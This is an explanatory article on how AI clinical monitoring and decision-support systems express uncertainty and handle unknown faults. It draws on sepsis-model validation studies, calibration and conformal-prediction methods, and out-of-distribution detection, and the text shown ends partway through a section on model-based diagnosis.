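# How AI monitoring and decision-support systems should communicate uncertainty and escalate unknown faults

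## What a monitoring system can tell its users, and how it misleads them

An AI monitoring system is software that tracks a patient, a machine or a stream of records and warns people when something appears to be wrong. Many of these systems are a form of decision support, meaning software that gives a person a prediction, a warning or advice and leaves the decision to them. The output is often an alert, a message the system sends unprompted when a score crosses a threshold or a rule is met.

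People usually judge monitoring systems by how often they are right, but how a system conveys doubt also matters, because users have to decide how much weight to give a message that is often only a few words, a colour or a number. Even an accurate model can mislead a nurse if the screen looks the same when the patient is well as when the software had too little data to judge.

### Three kinds of system

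A continuous monitor, such as the Apple Watch's hypertension notification feature, collects measurements in the background and alerts the user only when it detects a pattern. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) describes a 30-day study that checked the watch's notices against home blood pressure readings in adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. The watch notified 41.2 percent of the participants who had hypertension and 7.7 percent of those who did not.

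Other tools score patients or advise professionals within the record systems those professionals already use. The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment improves survival. The model computes a new risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and clinicians see an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets.

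OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers health questions from the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how urgently the system told people to seek care. The study used 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, and compared the system's answers with the judgement of three physicians. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the system recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of true emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it did well on textbook cases such as stroke, but directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

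Results vary a good deal with the model and the questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of respiratory questions, found that 4.7 percent of answers from ChatGPT-5.5 and 13.3 percent from Grok 4.1 conveyed too little urgency. In the high-risk scenarios, the figures were 8 and 22 percent. The two tests used different cases, so the gap between them does not measure progress. Unlike the other two kinds of system, chat systems have no fixed set of outputs. They mix warnings, reassurance and doubt in the same prose, and the reader has to sort them out.

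### Five possible messages

About any one case, a monitoring system may need to convey one of five things:

- A named danger, such as "possible sepsis". The user knows what to check for and what the treatment would be.
- No danger found. The system had adequate data and found none of the conditions on its list, which is a narrower claim than that the patient is well.
- Unsure between named options. The data fit two or more listed conditions, say pneumonia and heart failure, and a useful message names both so that the user can choose a test to separate them.
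- Something wrong but not identified. The data are abnormal, yet the system cannot name a cause.
- Unable to assess. The data are missing, too poor, or of a kind that the system cannot handle.

Real products often use one message for several different problems. The electrocardiogram app on the Apple Watch sorts each recording into one of a few classes, including normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and "inconclusive". Apple says a result can be inconclusive because the user has a pacemaker, the recording contains too little signal, or the recording shows signs of a heart condition the app was not built to recognise. In the app's first version, a loose strap could also produce this result, so a user who saw "inconclusive" could not tell whether to tighten the strap or see a doctor. According to Apple, version 2 added a separate "poor recording" result, which covers some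 of the cases where the app is unable to assess the heart rhythm.

A message that names no cause can still be useful if somebody acts on it. The Epic Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a hospital patient will soon need intensive care or die, whatever the reason. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* describes a group of 11 hospitals where crossing the index's highest-risk threshold directly alerted the rapid response team, the staff who go to the bedside of a worsening patient. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share of stays with a team call rose from 25.3 to 37.5 percent and deaths fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, calls the result an association, which is more accurate than the Becker's headline because other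 changes in care during the rollout could explain part of the fall.

Systems that only send alerts can convey less. A sepsis alert conveys the named danger, but the other four messages all produce no alert, so the clinician cannot tell them apart. This matters most for patients whom the model cannot assess. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model gives no reliable score in the first hour of care unless a blood count is available. Between 9.8 and 30.1 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital system, developed before a reliable score was available, when the absence of an alert carried no information.

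### Where the doubt comes from

Researchers divide a model's uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the case itself and remains however much the system has learned. It is common in early sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the physicians who tested the Epic model, said in the University of Michigan article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that it is often unclear whether a patient has sepsis while it is unfolding. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's own lack of knowledge, as when its training data contained few similar patients. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty calls for another test on the patient or for waiting.

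University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The model may have seen too few such patients, or their sepsis may be harder for anyone to predict, and it is hard to tell which from the results alone.

An unknown fault is an abnormal condition in a patient, a machine or the monitoring system itself that matches none of the conditions the system was built to identify. A tool with a short list of possible answers may force such a case into the nearest category or leave it out. Epic has acknowledged a mild version of this problem, saying that a sepsis threshold set low enough to catch more cases will also flag patients who are deteriorating for other reasons. Such an alert counts as a false alarm in a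 study of sepsis, even though the patient needs attention.

### Reading an alert: the 2021 sepsis study

By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using the first Epic Sepsis Model, and almost nobody outside the company had checked it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied it to 38,455 past hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. Their published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

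| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The base rate is how common the condition is before anyone consults the model (2,552 of 38,455, or 6.6 percent). Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags (843 of 2,552, or 33 percent). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (843 of 6,971, or about 12 percent). A clinician who answered every alert would have examined roughly eight patients to find one with sepsis.

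The bottom of the table shows that 1,709 of the 31,484 hospitalizations without an alert, or 5.4 percent, involved sepsis. The rate across all hospitalizations was 6.6 percent, so the absence of an alert lowered the chance of sepsis only slightly. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports the same result as a negative predictive value of 95 percent, meaning that 95 percent of the patients without an alert had no sepsis. That figure adds little reassurance, because 93.4 percent of all the patients had no sepsis.

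The effect is more extreme with rarer conditions. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* covers a test of Epic's model for children in 166,943 emergency visits, 189 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 64 percent of the cases and still had a negative predictive value of 99 percent. A device that never sent an alert would have done as well on that measure, because only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis. The researchers warned of a "false sense of security". False reassurance is the general term for a message, a normal result or a silence that leads someone to believe there is no danger when there is, or when the system could not determine whether there was.

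The same alert also means different things for different people because their base rates differ. ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch hypertension notifications may give false reassurance* gives estimates by age for the watch's hypertension notice. In adults under 30, the chance of hypertension is 14 percent beforehand, 47 percent after a notice and 10 percent without one. In those 60 and over, it is 45 percent beforehand and 81 percent after a notice. Without a notice, it is still 34 percent, or about one in three.

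Few users do this arithmetic at the bedside, and some show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, against other evidence. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* lists this bias among the hazards of such models, along with fatigue from too many alerts. The Michigan study compared scores with records and did not measure whether the model had misled any clinician.

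### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. It said that the researchers had analysed a hypothetical configuration without the tuning needed before real use. It also said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team trying to catch as many possible cases as it can, while attending physicians and nurses would want a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. The company denied being secretive, saying that its customers' administrators can see the full formula.

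The point about thresholds answers only the criticism about false alarms. Raising the threshold on the same scores would have reduced them, but it could not have caught any of the 1,709 missed cases and would probably have added to that number. Epic acknowledged in its statement that a setting with fewer false positives may miss more patients.

Epic's better argument was that the model exists to catch patients whom clinicians would otherwise overlook. It said the model would likely have caught 183 such patients in this study, counting those with sepsis whom it flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. The researchers cited the same 183 as evidence of weakness, because they made up only 7 percent of all sepsis cases. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, or about 38 for each of these patients. Whether it is worthwhile to check 38 patients to find one depends on how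 long a check takes and how much that patient would have benefited from earlier treatment, and a study of past records could not determine either.

The underlying disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. According to Singh, this trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, at the time they recognised it. When the Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted, the model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is easy to misread. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction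 tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* described the model as "63% effective at detecting sepsis early", although it had flagged 33 percent of the cases.

### The second version

Epic released a rebuilt model, version 2, in 2022. It uses a different method, an ensemble of decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using version 2 and more than 100 organisations still using version 1.

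This overlap has confused the later debate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 independent studies of Epic's tools. It found an AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, well below the company's range, and 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, close to Epic's 0.80. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies had mostly examined first-generation models. The company is right about sepsis. All three sepsis studies in the pool tested version 1, so the 0.65 is not evidence against its successor.

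The evidence on version 2 is better but mixed. In 2026 Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases it could score. At those thresholds, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for version 1 on the same patients.

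The absence of an alert also became more informative. The published rates imply that a Michigan patient with no alert had about a 2 percent chance of sepsis, down from 4.1 percent before taking the alert status into account. But those figures leave out patients with no usable score in the first hour. If the sepsis cases among them are counted as missed, the model flagged about 42 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases in advance rather than 60 percent.

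Clinicians also see alerts one at a time, and a score that updates every 15 minutes can cross the threshold repeatedly for the same patient. It took 21 to 35 individual alerts to find one case that developed within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in a Boston hospital group that ran version 2 without local tuning. There, 14.5 percent of positives were correct when counted by patient, compared with 4 percent when counted by individual prediction.

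The score runs from 0 to 100, like a percentage, but Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk of sepsis. In the nine hospitals they studied, a score of 9 gave the statistically best balance between missed cases and false alarms, and 11.4 percent of the patients who reached it had sepsis. The score's measured performance also varied, with an AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers applied. Turning such a score into a probability that a clinician can take at face value requires calibration, which means matching stated risks to observed frequencies.

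## How a system estimates its own uncertainty

Like the Epic score, a typical classifier's output resembles a percentage without being one. The classifier combines its inputs into a raw score z, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), then converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1, so that a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.9. The formula does not ensure that 90 of every 100 patients with an output of 0.9 have the condition.

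Training fits the outputs only to the training cases, and a flexible model can keep becoming more confident on those cases after it has stopped improving on new ones. When a condition is rare, developers also often give the positive cases extra weight in training so that the model learns to detect them, which makes the outputs higher than the real risk.

Language models assign probabilities to the next piece of text, and the probability that the next word is "pneumonia" is not the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, compared two versions of a medical image model, one that wrote its answer as text and one that gave a probability for each option on a list. The two versions were about equally accurate at recognising findings on chest X-rays, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.30 for the text version and 0.01 for the list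 version. The output format may not explain the whole difference, because the list version also received more detailed training labels, and Tang and Chen had to reconstruct the text version's probabilities from its written answers.

### Checking the numbers against outcomes

Suppose a model has given risks to 200 patients whose outcomes are now known. To keep the arithmetic short, this invented model uses only four values:

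| Stated risk | Patients | Had the condition | Observed rate | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 5 points |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0 points |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots the stated risk along the bottom and the observed rate up the side. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here the first point lies above the diagonal and the last two lie below it, so the model understates low risks and overstates high ones. Because real scores take many values, analysts first sort them into bins, such as 0 to 10 percent.

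The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of patients in each bin: 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.06, or six percentage points. The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out, but narrowing them leaves fewer patients in each, which makes the true rate harder to estimate. With only 20 patients in the last row, the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 86 percent.

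The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so it needs no bins. The outcome counts as 1 if the patient had the condition and 0 if not. A patient with a stated risk of 90 percent adds 0.01 to the total if they had the condition and 0.81 if they did not. The score for the 200 patients is 0.150, where 0 would be perfect. The simplest comparison is to give every patient the base rate of 24.5 percent, which scores 0.185.

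A lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration, because the score also improves when a model better separates high-risk from low-risk patients. The score equals calibration error minus separation, plus a constant set by the base rate. In this example, that is 0.0068 − 0.0415 + 0.1850 = 0.1503.

The calibration intercept and slope describe the direction of the error. Analysts fit a line that predicts the logit of the true risk from the logit of the stated risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme. Analysts usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1. It shows whether the stated risks are too high or too low overall, and 0 is ideal. The invented model has an intercept of only −0.09, because its risks add up to 51 expected cases and 49 occurred. But its slope is 0.62, and its most confident predictions are badly off.

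### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration corrects a model's stated probabilities without retraining it. Platt scaling does this by applying a fitted line to the logits. For the patients in the table, the best-fitting line (intercept −0.40, slope 0.62) changes 90 percent to 72, 60 to 46, 20 to 22 and 5 to 10, all close to the observed rates. In practice, developers fit the line on one group of patients and check it on another.

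Temperature scaling is even simpler and divides every logit by the same number, called the temperature. A temperature of 2 changes a predicted probability of 90 percent to 75 percent and leaves 50 percent unchanged. It can therefore reduce overconfidence, but it cannot correct a model that overestimates every risk. Isotonic regression fits a rising series of steps, which can follow a more irregular pattern but needs more data.

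None of these methods helps a model distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, because two patients with the same raw score will get the same corrected risk.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows that recalibration can work well on patients like those a model was trained on, but that the improvement may not carry over to patients elsewhere. The study trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease in patients from a hospital in India. Isotonic regression cut one model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.345 to 0.022, but Platt scaling raised another's from 0.031 to 0.307. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, the best-calibrated version of every model had an ECE between 0.68 and 0.76.

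That test was deliberately harsh. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so the study filled them with typical values from India. Only 24 percent of the Boston patients had kidney disease, compared with 62.5 percent in the Indian data. An ECE near 0.76 is what a model would get by giving every patient a 100 percent risk. Refitting the correction on local patients with known outcomes, the usual remedy, would have achieved little because the models' AUROC had fallen to between 0.48 and 0.58, about the level of chance. A well-calibrated version would have given almost every patient a risk of about 24 percent.

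### What ensembles can repair

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. The system averages their outputs, which makes the result less extreme where the models disagree and less overconfident than a single model's. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by running one model several times with random parts switched off. Both methods reduce random errors from training, but not errors that all the models share because they learned from the same incomplete records.

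An ensemble can also be built from one language model given different sets of instructions. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to predict which anti-seizure drugs doctors in Uganda would prescribe to children. The system revised its instructions in rounds as it worked through the records of 50 patients, and the researchers averaged the predictions from the five best sets. Averaging raised agreement with the doctor's prescription from 66 to 70 percent in one group of patients and from 73 to 75 percent in another. Precision was 95 percent for the half of cases with the highest confidence. That confidence relates to what the local doctor would prescribe, which may differ from what is best for the child.

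### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of diagnoses, chosen so that the set contains the right one in a fixed share of cases, without changing the model's scores. It works with any model, calibrated or not. For example, a hospital that wants 90 percent coverage could apply it using 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses that the model did not see in training.

1. For each case, calculate a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the confirmed diagnosis. If the model gave it 0.70, the score is 0.30.
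2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose this 90th score is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model assigns a breathless patient probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for heart failure, 0.10 for a blood clot in the lung and 0.05 for everything else, the set contains only pneumonia and heart failure. The method does not account for how dangerous a missed diagnosis would be, so the set excludes the clot even though it may be the most urgent of the three to rule out.

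The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, an assumption called exchangeability. The score for that patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It has a 90 in 100 chance of landing in the first 90, and whenever it does, the set contains the true diagnosis.

The 90 percent is an average over patients, so the breathless patient does not necessarily have a 90 percent chance of having pneumonia or heart failure. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites earlier proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case when the inputs vary continuously.

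Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) show in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that coverage can meet its target on average and still be much lower for some groups. If 95 percent of patients are white and 5 percent are black, coverage of 92 percent for white patients and 62 percent for black patients still meets a 90 percent target. In their test on images of seven skin conditions, overall coverage was on target, but it was higher for harmless moles and lower for melanoma. They also warn against treating a set with a single diagnosis as 90 percent certain, since the guarantee applies to all sets together, not to single-diagnosis sets alone.

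The result can be much worse when the outcome that matters is rare. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports on models that predicted deaths among intensive care patients in 82 American hospitals. One model reached 89.5 percent coverage against a target of 90, but only 16.1 percent of the patients who died had "death" in their prediction set. Fewer than 11 percent of patients died, so the method could miss most of the deaths and still come close to its target by being right about the survivors.

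Calibrating separately by outcome and level of risk raised coverage of deaths to 90.8 percent, but 63.7 percent of patients then received a set containing both death and survival. Such a set cannot be wrong, but it gives the doctor no information. Some of the study's other sets were empty because neither outcome was probable enough to pass the cut-off. An empty set does not mean that nothing is wrong, and You and colleagues note that a hospital would need a policy for handling it.

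### When the patients change

The counting argument fails if new patients differ from the calibration cases, and a change in how common each disease is can be enough. Suppose the prediction sets at a skin clinic contain the right answer for 95 percent of harmless lesions and 45 percent of cancers. If one lesion in ten is cancer, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 percent. At a referral centre where four in ten are cancer, the same model with the same cut-off has a coverage of 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 45 = 75 percent.

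Mehrtens and colleagues found this effect in images of lymph node tissue when they changed the proportion that showed tumour. Coverage also fell below the target on slides from clinics that had not contributed to training. Refitting the cut-off on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage, but every new site would need its own labelled cases. Coverage was between 21 and 25 percent in Eniolade's Boston test, where the patient mix and the available data both changed.

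Checking coverage on validation data, as developers usually do before release, gives little warning of poor coverage later. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 period, found coverage of 84 to almost 100 percent on validation data and 12 to 100 percent on later data. A method that keeps adjusting the cut-off as outcomes arrive brought average coverage back to its target but made the prediction sets much less informative. In a hospital, the method would also depend on learning outcomes quickly, which is easier for tomorrow's blood test than for death within 30 days.

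Pooling data from several hospitals can hide a coverage shortfall at one, because excess coverage at another cancels it out. A study by You et al. calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement in their records. For one model, this cut the coverage error in the worse-served group by 1.9 percentage points when all the test hospitals were pooled, but by less than half a percentage point when each hospital was measured separately and the results were averaged. A hospital that buys a system based on a multi-site study therefore needs to check coverage on its own patients.

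### Why good averages can fail rare conditions

Ordinary calibration measures have the same weakness as average coverage, because the many patients without a rare condition dominate the result. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. Their main model, MedFuse, which combines health records with chest X-rays, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.1 percentage points, averaged over the conditions. This rose to 49 points when they counted only patients who had the condition being predicted.

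The second figure overstates the miscalibration. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 10 percent risk of illness, and ten are ill. The model is perfectly calibrated for this group, but among the ten ill patients the stated risk is 10 percent and the observed rate is 100 percent, a gap of 90 points. A large error among ill patients can therefore come from miscalibration or from a model's inability to distinguish them from healthy patients.

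The study's results on abstention, where the system withholds its least certain predictions, are better evidence of a problem. If the uncertainty scores identified the predictions most likely to be wrong, performance on the rest should improve. MedFuse had an AUROC of 0.739 when it answered every case and an average of 0.705 across different levels of abstention. Part of the drop came from extreme levels, where very few ill patients remained, but for many conditions performance stalled or fell at moderate levels too.

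Temperature scaling did not change the 0.705 figure, because dividing all the logits by the same number does not change which predictions are closest to 50 percent. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the figure to 0.764 but more than doubled the average expected calibration error (ECE), and the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant.

Systems usually measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at a risk of 50 percent and falls toward zero as the risk approaches 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a patient has an 8 percent risk of a disease that normally affects 2 percent of people. That is four times the usual risk, but its entropy is fairly low, so the system outputs "no". Another patient has a 45 percent risk of a common condition. That is close to maximum entropy, so the system refers the patient to a doctor. A single confidence cut-off thus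 withholds answers on the common condition and gives false reassurance about the rare one, even if both risks are perfectly calibrated. A better cut-off has to account for the harm each kind of error does.

### CURA

Some researchers try to make a model less overconfident during training instead of correcting it afterwards. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three existing language models for clinical text to predict five outcomes from hospital discharge summaries, including death within seven days of discharge. They then froze each language model, used it to turn each summary into a list of numbers, and trained 32 small classifiers on those numbers, averaging their outputs. This second stage adds two penalties to the usual training objective.

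The first penalty is for confident mistakes. If a is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and u is the entropy of its prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is −(1 − a) log u − a log(1 − u). For a patient with a stated 2 percent risk of death, the penalty is 0.19 if the patient lives and 1.92 if the patient dies. The second penalty compares each patient with the 100 or 200 patients who have the most similar summaries, and pulls the stated risk toward the share of that group who had the outcome. The pull is strongest when the group's outcomes are mixed.

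Wang and colleagues compared CURA with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble, and the same classifiers without the penalties. CURA had the best Brier score for all five outcomes and all three language models. The table gives the results for one of the models, BioGPT. The last column, calculated by simple arithmetic, shows the score for giving every patient the base rate as their risk.

| Outcome | Base rate | No penalties | Ensemble | CURA | Same risk for all |
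|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Over one day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

CURA halved the error for seven-day deaths but still did worse than a constant prediction on every outcome. This is probably because all the methods gave extra weight to rare outcomes in training, which inflates the predicted risks. A constant prediction is useless for deciding whom to treat, whereas CURA ranked patients well for seven-day death, with an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.852 without the penalties. Recalibrating CURA's output afterwards might combine good ranking with believable risks.

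The study also measured a false reassurance rate, the share of patients with the outcome whose stated risk and uncertainty were both below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate for four of the five outcomes. But the uncertainty is just the entropy of the stated risk, and it falls below 0.1 only when the risk is under about 1.3 percent. A model can therefore improve on this measure by overstating everyone's risk, and an accurate model would do badly on seven-day death, where the average risk is below 1 percent.

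In *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know*, Miller quotes the study's lead author, who described the main result as better calibration with no loss in the ability to tell high-risk from low-risk cases. That is fair as a comparison with the other methods, but it does not mean that clinicians could take the stated risks at face value. The study also used past records from a single centre.

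### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

The numbers so far don't distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from an ambiguous case, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. The standard way to separate them is to compare predictions from an ensemble of models. If two models both give a patient a 50 percent risk, their predictions indicate aleatoric uncertainty. If one gives 1 percent and the other 99 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty.

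In the calculation, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is 1 bit in both examples. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the remainder. The first pair of models therefore has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and 0 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while the second has 0.08 and 0.92. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) also describes a method based on similar past cases. Aleatoric uncertainty is high if the nearest cases had different outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty is high if even the nearest cases are far away. Distance to the nearest cases is also commonly used to detect inputs unlike the training data.

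In practice, the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that none of the methods it tested separated them, and that most pairs of estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, where 1 means they rank the cases identically. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports that, as a result, aleatoric and epistemic estimates are about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting where human labellers will disagree.

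Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, describe one way that separating epistemic uncertainty from noise in the data can fail. They trained an ensemble on artificial data, part of which had almost no noise but followed a pattern that was hard to learn. All the members missed the pattern in the same way, so they agreed with each other and the epistemic estimate was low. The method therefore attributed their shared error to noise. In a hospital, the same failure would make a gap in the model's knowledge look like an ambiguous case, and staff might order another test or wait when they should have disregarded the model.

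*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping the distinction and deriving the measure of uncertainty from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong. Some evidence favours keeping the distinction. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a method whose epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors while its aleatoric estimate tracked real ambiguity in the input. But the aleatoric part worked only on datasets that recorded how often human labellers disagreed. Patient records often contain one final diagnosis with no record of disagreement, so a hospital would usually have to collect several independent opinions on the same cases before it could train such a system or check whether it separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly.

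## Recognising a fault the system cannot name

Uncertainty estimates usually give the likelihood that a patient has each listed condition, assuming the right one is on the list. A model's predicted risks can match observed frequencies for every listed disease and still give no warning of a disease its developers left out.

### Why a fixed list leads to confident mistakes

A classifier with several possible labels computes a logit z_c for each label c and usually converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax formula, p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k), where the sum runs over all the labels. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the formula divides all the probability among the known labels, whatever the input is.

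Suppose a chest X-ray model has three labels. For a typical pneumonia patient, the logits are 4.0 for pneumonia, 1.0 for heart failure and 0.5 for normal lungs, which softmax converts to 92.6, 4.6 and 2.8 percent. The next X-ray shows a collapsed lung, which is not one of the labels, and the logits are −6.0, −9.0 and −9.5. The output is again 92.6 percent pneumonia, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. The low logits show that the image matches every label poorly, but softmax removes that information.

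Looking at the raw logits would help in this case, but a new condition can also produce high logits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that training rewards a classifier only for learning the features that separate the listed classes. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the picture contains some of those features. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and a standard detection method separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

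Medical image classifiers can also be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a classifier to recognise surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it labelled an instrument in familiar footage a "grasper", its average confidence was 79 percent. On footage of robotic kidney surgery in pigs, with instruments it had not seen in training, its average confidence in the same label was 94 percent. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a person would have sent more of the familiar images than the unfamiliar ones.

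The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own radiology model, includes an artificial X-ray with an apple-shaped object. The model labelled the object a prosthesis, and a map of the image regions that influenced the answer was brightest over the apple. This single demonstration does not show how often such errors occur.

### Detecting, locating and naming

Detecting a fault means establishing that something is wrong, locating it means finding the part responsible, and naming it means identifying the kind of fault. A driver who hears a new grinding noise from the front left wheel has detected a fault and roughly located it, and can stop the car without knowing whether the bearing or the brake has failed.

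Detecting a fault requires a good description of normal behaviour, while naming it requires a description of that particular fault, which developers may not have if the fault is rare or new. A classifier with a fixed list of labels only tries to name faults, and it can label an unlisted fault "normal" if that label is on the list.

A system can also fail to locate a fault. Kuhn and de Kleer's *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models* describes interaction faults, in which a machine fails although each component meets its specification, so testing the parts one by one would find nothing wrong. Similarly, two drugs that are each safe at the prescribed dose can harm a patient when taken together.

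### Matching deviations to known faults

Model-based diagnosis starts from a description of how a machine should behave. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes how a program predicts what each measurement should be and uses the differences from the actual measurements to guide the search for the fault. Many industrial systems then compare the pattern of differences with fault signatures, the patterns that known faults produce.

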